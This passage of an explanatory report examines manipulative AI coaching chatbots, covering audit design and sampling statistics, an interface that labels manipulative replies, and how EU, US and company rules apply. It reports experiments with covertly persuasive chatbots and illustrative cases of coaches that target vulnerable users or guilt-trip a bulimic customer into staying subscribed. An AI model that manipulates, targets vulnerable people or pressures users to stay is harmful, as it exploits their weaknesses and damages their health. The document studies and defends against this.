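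A test before release is little evidence of how a coach will behave after the company changes it, as happened with the chatbot Tessa. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can find it by regularly sending the same prompts and looking for changes in the replies. A coaching company can do the same after every update, using test conversations written by clinicians. These tests won't catch a problem that depends on months of stored memory, so someone also has to read real conversations.

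Complaints are a poor substitute for testing. People given the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than other participants to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less keen to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often, so a company that tracked only usage would not have noticed a problem.

### Labels that show users the tactics

Another approach is to help users detect manipulation themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that labels manipulative replies during the conversation. After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply classifies the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on the reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation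 of the tactic and the hidden goal it may serve.

In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking large risks with their money. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the labels, and 3.3 points with them.

The result is impressive, but the experiment gave the interface information it wouldn't normally have. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and recorded it, and the labels came from that record. A company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to supply such a record. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched either researcher's, so the team abandoned this approach for the experiment.

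Labels also rely largely on users to resist manipulation themselves. Even with labels, about 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still said it had influenced them. A gambler like Theo may know why he got a free bet and still want it. Leila might read that the coach is praising her for eating less and see nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", in which warnings make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a harmful chatbot. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether people learn to ignore the labels.

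### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose auditors pick 300 of a coach's conversations at random, read them and find no failures. If the coach failed in 1% of all its conversations, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So the auditors can say with about 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is no more than 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of conversations.)

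A coach can have a low overall failure rate and still often fail vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of the conversations are with vulnerable users, and the coach fails in half of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. About one such coach in 20 would pass the audit, because the 300 conversations would include only about six with vulnerable users, and the coach might handle all of those well.

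The table shows what happens at other failure rates. The last column is for a different audit of only 60 conversations, all with vulnerable users.

| Failure rate with vulnerable users | Overall failure rate | Chance that 300 random conversations look clean | Chance that 60 conversations with vulnerable users look clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | Almost none |
| 25% | 0.5% | 22% | Almost none |
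| 10% | 0.2% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 74% | 5% |

A coach that fails one vulnerable user in ten would probably pass the larger audit and almost certainly fail the smaller one. Auditors sampling at random would have to read about 3,000 conversations to find 60 with vulnerable users. A model can learn to single out a group this small, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users.

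These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only half, 300 conversations with no detected failures are compatible with an overall failure rate of 2%, which could mean that the coach fails every vulnerable user. The figures also assume that the conversations are independent. Three hundred conversations with 20 people provide much weaker evidence than 300 with different people, because a coach that has learned one user's weakness may exploit it repeatedly. Auditors should therefore sample people first, read several weeks of each person's conversations, and count how many people the coach failed.

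### An audit that looks for people at risk

The example is a reason to choose a separate sample from each group the coach might harm, such as people with a restrictive eating disorder, people who binge, people recovering from either, gamblers and heavy drinkers. Results from sixty people who binge can't show that the coach is safe for gamblers. Auditors still need a random sample of everyone else, because some vulnerable people will show no sign that auditors know to look for.

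An audit could have four stages, starting with those that put nobody at risk:

1. **Simulated users.** Clinicians and people who have had these conditions write the profiles. Some of the simulated users disclose their illness, some only hint at it and some hide it.
2. **Past conversations.** With users' permission, auditors read several weeks of conversations from people in each group. Some of these people have disclosed a problem. Others show warning signs, such as a target that keeps falling or messages late at night after losses.
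3. **A supervised trial.** Volunteers from each group use the coach for several months while their clinicians follow their health.
4. **Monitoring.** The company repeats the first stage after every update, and the auditors read a new sample of conversations at regular intervals.

The auditors should write down what counts as a failure before they read anything. They need separate measures for the two kinds of harm.

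| Measure | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
| Share of people who get false claims or groundless guilt, fear or urgency | Process |
| Difference between replies to two simulated users who are identical except for one sign of illness or craving | Process |
| Replies to people who say goodbye or try to cancel | Process |
| Whether people still want a type of message once they know why the coach sends it | Process |
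| Symptoms, drinks or bets over several months, compared with similar people who don't use the coach | Outcome |

The paired conversations are especially useful for finding a coach that has learned to target people. If it tells a calm user to keep his betting block but tells a desperate one that a small bet won't hurt, something has gone wrong, even if neither reply contains a cue from DeepMind's list. But a coach should respond differently to someone with anorexia, so clinicians have to judge whether the different response helps her.

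Asking people whether they still want a message once they understand it is a good way to detect influence that depends on secrecy. It works badly when illness shapes the answer. Leila, for example, may want the praise even more once she understands it, so in her case the auditors should give more weight to the clinicians' ratings and to her health.

At least two clinicians should rate each conversation without knowing which version of the coach produced it. Mixing in conversations with known failures would show how many failures the raters miss. The auditors also need the company's records of its experiments, because the text of a message doesn't show why the company chose it.

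Finally, the auditors should report the results for each group separately. If the coach failed six of the 60 gamblers and nobody else, and gamblers are 2% of its users, the company could truthfully advertise an overall failure rate of 0.2%. A gambler deciding whether to use the coach needs to know that the rate for gamblers was 10%.

### When to stop, and what not to test

One reply can be bad enough to end an audit. If the coach tells someone who has fainted not to see a doctor, the company should withdraw the feature at once. After it fixes the problem, the auditors have to restart their count from zero, because they are now testing a different coach.

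For less serious failures, the auditors should fix the sample size in advance. Otherwise a company can keep adding conversations until the failure rate looks low enough. Even one planned second chance makes an audit more lenient. Suppose a coach passes if 60 people's conversations are clean, but one failure is forgiven if the next 33 people's are clean. A coach that fails 5% of people would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

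In the supervised trial, clinicians should be able to take a volunteer off the coach at any time. An independent group should review the results as they come in and stop the trial if people using the coach do worse than the comparison group by more than an agreed margin. Even if a small trial shows no such difference, that doesn't prove the coach is safe, since serious relapses may be too rare to show up.

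In DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to manipulate participants. Researchers should not repeat that design with people at risk. The supplements in the study didn't exist, and all participants had the deception explained to them afterwards through a video and a compulsory quiz. But an explanation afterwards would not return money a gambler had already lost. Researchers can instead compare the coach with a version that leaves out a doubtful technique, such as streaks, and test deliberately manipulative messages only on simulated users.

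Sampling people at risk, like screening new users, produces a sensitive list. The auditors should be independent, ask for consent, keep the list away from the company's marketing staff and delete it when they finish. Asking for consent will make the sample less representative, because people who hide an illness are probably the most likely to refuse. Simulated users who hide an illness can only partly make up for this.

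Auditors who read real conversations may also come across a person in immediate danger. They have to decide beforehand who will contact that person and how quickly, and explain this plan to users when asking permission to read their conversations.

Publishing everything would be unwise too. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because records of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model. A record of which messages got gamblers to bet again would be even more dangerous. The auditors can publish their methods, definitions and failure rates, and let a second team check the conversations under the same restrictions.

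## How laws and company rules draw the line

A company may have broken no law even if an audit shows that its AI coach makes some users feel guilty without reason. Under most laws that apply to AI coaches, manipulation is illegal only if it comes with something else, such as serious harm, an effect on a purchase, or bad intent.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, two of which involve manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, while Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Regulators can fine a company that breaks either rule up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

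According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, a practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

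The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these conditions in the most detail. They advise regulators but don't bind the courts. The Commission reads the ban as covering both the company that makes a language model and the one that builds a coach on it. Developers who release an AI system under a free and open-source licence are exempt from many of the Act's duties, but not from this ban.

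The Commission says manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could count. No one has to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get good ratings during training. Theo's recovery coach learned to tell him that one small bet wouldn't hurt in this way. However, the Act uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", and a company could ask a court to give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does. The Commission also makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

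A technique materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Regulators normally consider the effect on the average member of the group that the system affects. When the manipulation is personalised, they can consider the effect on a particular person instead. This is important for AI coaches that write a different reply to each user.

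Many coaching cases would not meet the last condition, that the harm be significant. The Commission's factors include how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Psychological harm counts, even if it builds up slowly. A relapse into anorexia would surely be significant enough, but an unwanted month of a diet app normally wouldn't be.

In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise dangerously. If the company could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the chatbot falls under the ban even though nobody intended the harm. The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot that gets people to diet dangerously.

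### Is an eating disorder a disability?

For people in the groups it protects, Article 5(1)(b) requires no proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Whether Leila's anorexia or Theo's gambling problem counts as a disability therefore affects what has to be proved.

The Commission describes disability as a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone's full participation in society. When discussing disability, it doesn't say whether eating disorders or addictions qualify. Elsewhere, it mentions eating disorders as one of the harms that addictive design can do to young people.

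Anorexia that has kept someone out of work or university for years seems to fit the description well. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that, in employment law, obesity isn't automatically a disability but can be one if it limits a person's working life in the long term. By that reasoning, someone who has had symptoms for two months, or whose disordered eating causes few problems, probably isn't covered. Addiction is more contested. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, excludes compulsive gambling. The EU's definition doesn't, so a severe gambling disorder might qualify.

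The law may also protect a gambler because of his debts, since the Commission says over-indebtedness can be a relevant economic situation. But the weakness the system exploits must result from that situation. This would cover a betting company's chatbot that plays on Theo's despair about money, but not one that plays only on his craving. Loneliness doesn't qualify either, because it can happen to anyone. In these cases regulators can still use Article 5(1)(a), where any kind of weakness can be relevant.

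The system also has to *exploit* the vulnerability. The Commission says that an app doesn't exploit disabled people just by being inaccessible to them. But it says a company does exploit people in poverty if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that serious harm is likely, and doesn't fix the problem. If the same approach applies to illness, a company that finds out its coach is harming people with bulimia has to act, which unfortunately also gives companies a reason not to find out.

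### Persuasion, treatment and quitting smoking

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion is transparent, gives people accurate information, and may appeal to their emotions as well as to reason. An app may also use subliminal techniques to help people learn a language if it tells them so and they freely agree. Similar techniques are allowed in psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent. A diet app doesn't qualify for this medical exception just by calling itself therapeutic.

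A more surprising example from the Commission is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Users feel some discomfort and stress while they quit. Without mentioning consent, the Commission says the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to users' health outweighs it.

Process harm alone isn't enough to violate Article 5. The company that secretly scheduled Leila's breaks at mealtimes would probably not be breaking this law, and a fake health scare that got someone to quit smoking might not break it either. People who think manipulation is wrong in itself will find this unsatisfactory. The EU can reply that fines this large require a threshold, and that other laws apply to less serious cases.

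### Consumer law

The most important of those other laws is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. It doesn't require significant harm, but it applies only to what it calls transactional decisions, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. It can therefore cover a guilt trip that gets Martin to renew his subscription, but not one that gets him to cook dinner.

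In a commercial health app, the two kinds of decision often merge. Suppose a coach recommends a fish oil whose maker pays for the recommendation. The advice may be good, but hiding the payment is misleading if users would have decided differently had they known.

A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A coach with information about when a user feels worst about her body arguably has that sort of power over her. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021) reinterprets the directive's key concepts and argues that it has an important role in combating manipulation by health apps. The directive already bans one kind of guilt trip, in which a trader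 tells customers that his job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy.

Authorities usually ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That standard would permit many guilt trips, because they may only annoy the average user. But if a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, authorities consider the average member of that group instead. Because the test depends on what the trader should have foreseen, a user doesn't lose this protection by hiding her illness. She may also be vulnerable to pressure about her weight even if she is well educated and good with technology.

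In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the company's business model, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It would also replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" in the list of vulnerabilities, and add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The addition might help a gambler who has severe cravings but isn't disabled.

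*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would also add an off switch for addictive features and subscriptions. The proposal isn't law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may change it. Even if they don't, courts might have to decide whether a sentence written by a language model is part of an "interface". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says it remains to be considered whether the proposal protects people well enough in relation to AI agents.

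### Texas and the problem of intent

A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to physically harm themselves, harm others or commit a crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation.

A character built to promote starvation might break this law, if a court accepts that starving oneself is physical self-harm. Tessa clearly wouldn't have broken it, because neither Cass nor the National Eating Disorders Association wanted anyone to become ill.

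Intent can be hard to establish even when a chatbot's behaviour is obvious. Betting on elections is a crime in Texas. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) asked five chatbots, ten times each, where someone in Austin could bet $100 on a Senate race. In 48 of the 50 tests, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market. When asked directly, all five mentioned the Texas ban, though they tended to add that federal law might override it. Prem and Kshirsagar don't try to settle whether this counts as intentionally encouraging a crime, and a company could say its chatbot was only answering a question.

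The argument for requiring intent is that it seems unfair to punish an honest company for a rare bad reply, since companies can't predict everything a language model will write. But a company that never checks what its coach tells vulnerable users will seldom have the intent that Texas requires. Under a rule based only on effects, a careful company could break the law through bad luck. The Commission's reading of Article 5 doesn't require intent, but it takes into account what the company could have foreseen and what it did to prevent harm. This fits coaching better, because a company can foresee the risk to people with eating disorders even when it can't predict individual replies.

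### Wellness, therapy and safety claims in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An app's status therefore depends heavily on what its maker claims it does. An app marketed for weight management is normally a wellness product, but one marketed as a treatment for anorexia is not. The FDA's guidance uses eating disorders as an example of what falls outside wellness.

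Rather perversely, a company that sells a diet coach to everyone, including people with bulimia, usually doesn't have to show the FDA that its product is safe and works, while a company that designs software for people with bulimia and says so may have to.

Several states have passed laws on chatbots and mental health. In 2025 Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals, who may still use AI for supporting tasks, and Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising in their conversations. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm but doesn't name eating disorders. Another California bill, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have kept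 companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging harms such as disordered eating.

These laws mostly don't cover AI diet coaches, which talk about meals and don't claim to be therapists or companions. But a coach that spends an hour discussing why a user hates her body may be doing something very like therapy, even if the company calls it something else.

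General consumer law applies more broadly. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also accuse it of exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The states have yet to prove their claims, and OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and that no system can be perfect.

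Iowa's attorney general says that OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe even though the chatbot gives dangerous advice. If that argument succeeds, a state could sue any coaching company over a coach advertised as safe for everyone, without having to define manipulation or show that the company wanted to hurt anybody. A company that made no such promise would be harder to sue for deception, but federal law also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

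### What the AI companies' own rules forbid

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating, or to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts.

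Under the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and it should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The rule about emotion is close to Noggle's view that an emotion should fit the facts. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it talks about but may not turn it against their users' basic interests, for example by having it create false urgency. Anthropic's usage policy has also treated promoting disordered eating as a form of promoting self-harm.

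Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should not give instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. In September 2025 Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to the dangers it monitors in its most capable models. This category covers models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations, so a guilt trip from a diet coach would fall far below the threshold.

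Rules on disordered eating and rules on manipulation cover different failures. A filter for starvation advice won't flag "You're letting yourself down", and a rule against groundless guilt won't stop a model from calmly writing a harmful meal plan. Companies can also change their policies at any time, and users generally can't enforce them directly.

### A diet coach that won't let a customer leave

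Ella is 29 and has had bulimia for six years. She subscribes to an AI diet coach and has never told it about her illness. When she tries to cancel, it writes, "You promised yourself you'd change. Are you really going to let yourself down again?" She feels ashamed and stays subscribed for another four months, dieting harder and bingeing more often.

A language model wrote the message. The company had tested several styles of reply and kept the one that led to the fewest cancellations, without asking why it worked. The company knows that some of its customers must have eating disorders, but it has no record of Ella's.

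The table applies each rule to her case as if she lived where that rule applies.

| Rule | Does it reach the coach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | The guilt may count as manipulative, but someone has to link it to significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not | Bulimia may be a disability, but the coach sends the same message to everyone |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably | The message puts pressure on a decision about keeping a subscription |
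| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably, if it becomes law | It would ban manipulative interfaces |
| Texas's AI law | No | The company wanted her money and didn't aim to make her harm herself |
| FDA device rules | No | The company sells a wellness product |
| State laws on AI therapy and companions | Probably not | The coach doesn't present itself as a therapist or companion |
| US consumer protection law | Possibly | A state could argue that the practice is unfair, or that the company's safety claims are false |
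| AI companies' policies | Depends on the model | Anthropic's rule against exploiting emotions fits well, while rules about disordered eating don't |

The directive fits best because cancelling is a transactional decision. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities also consider whether the trader has put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. The company might reply that the average customer would ignore the message. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues give this argument some support, since needy and complaining replies made people more inclined to quit an app. But a company that sells weight loss can reasonably be expected to foresee that some customers will have eating disorders, so an authority could ask how the message affects the average person with bulimia. If Ella won, she might get her money back, but the directive was not designed to compensate her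 for becoming more ill.

Article 5(1)(a) gives more weight to Ella's illness but requires much more evidence. The company would argue that she might have dieted just as hard without the coach, and research hasn't settled whether diet apps cause eating disorders or attract people who have them. It could also say that it isn't responsible for outside circumstances it couldn't foresee. That defence would be good if a user became depressed after a bereavement she never mentioned, but it is poor here because bulimia is a foreseeable risk for a diet company.

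Article 5(1)(b) would be much more likely to apply if the company's software had learned that guilt works best on people whose food diaries show long gaps followed by very large meals, and sent guilt-inducing messages mainly to them. This would be true even if nobody at the company had used the word "bulimia". In its discussion of poverty, the Commission accepts that a company can target a protected group through a closely related characteristic, such as a postal code.

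If the coach had instead let Ella cancel in one step but praised her every day for eating less, consumer law would cover much less of the coach's conduct, unless the praise kept her paying. Article 5(1)(a) would still apply only if the praise counted as a manipulative or deceptive technique. A regulator could find that the coach had made Ella's illness worse and still struggle to show that it had manipulated her.
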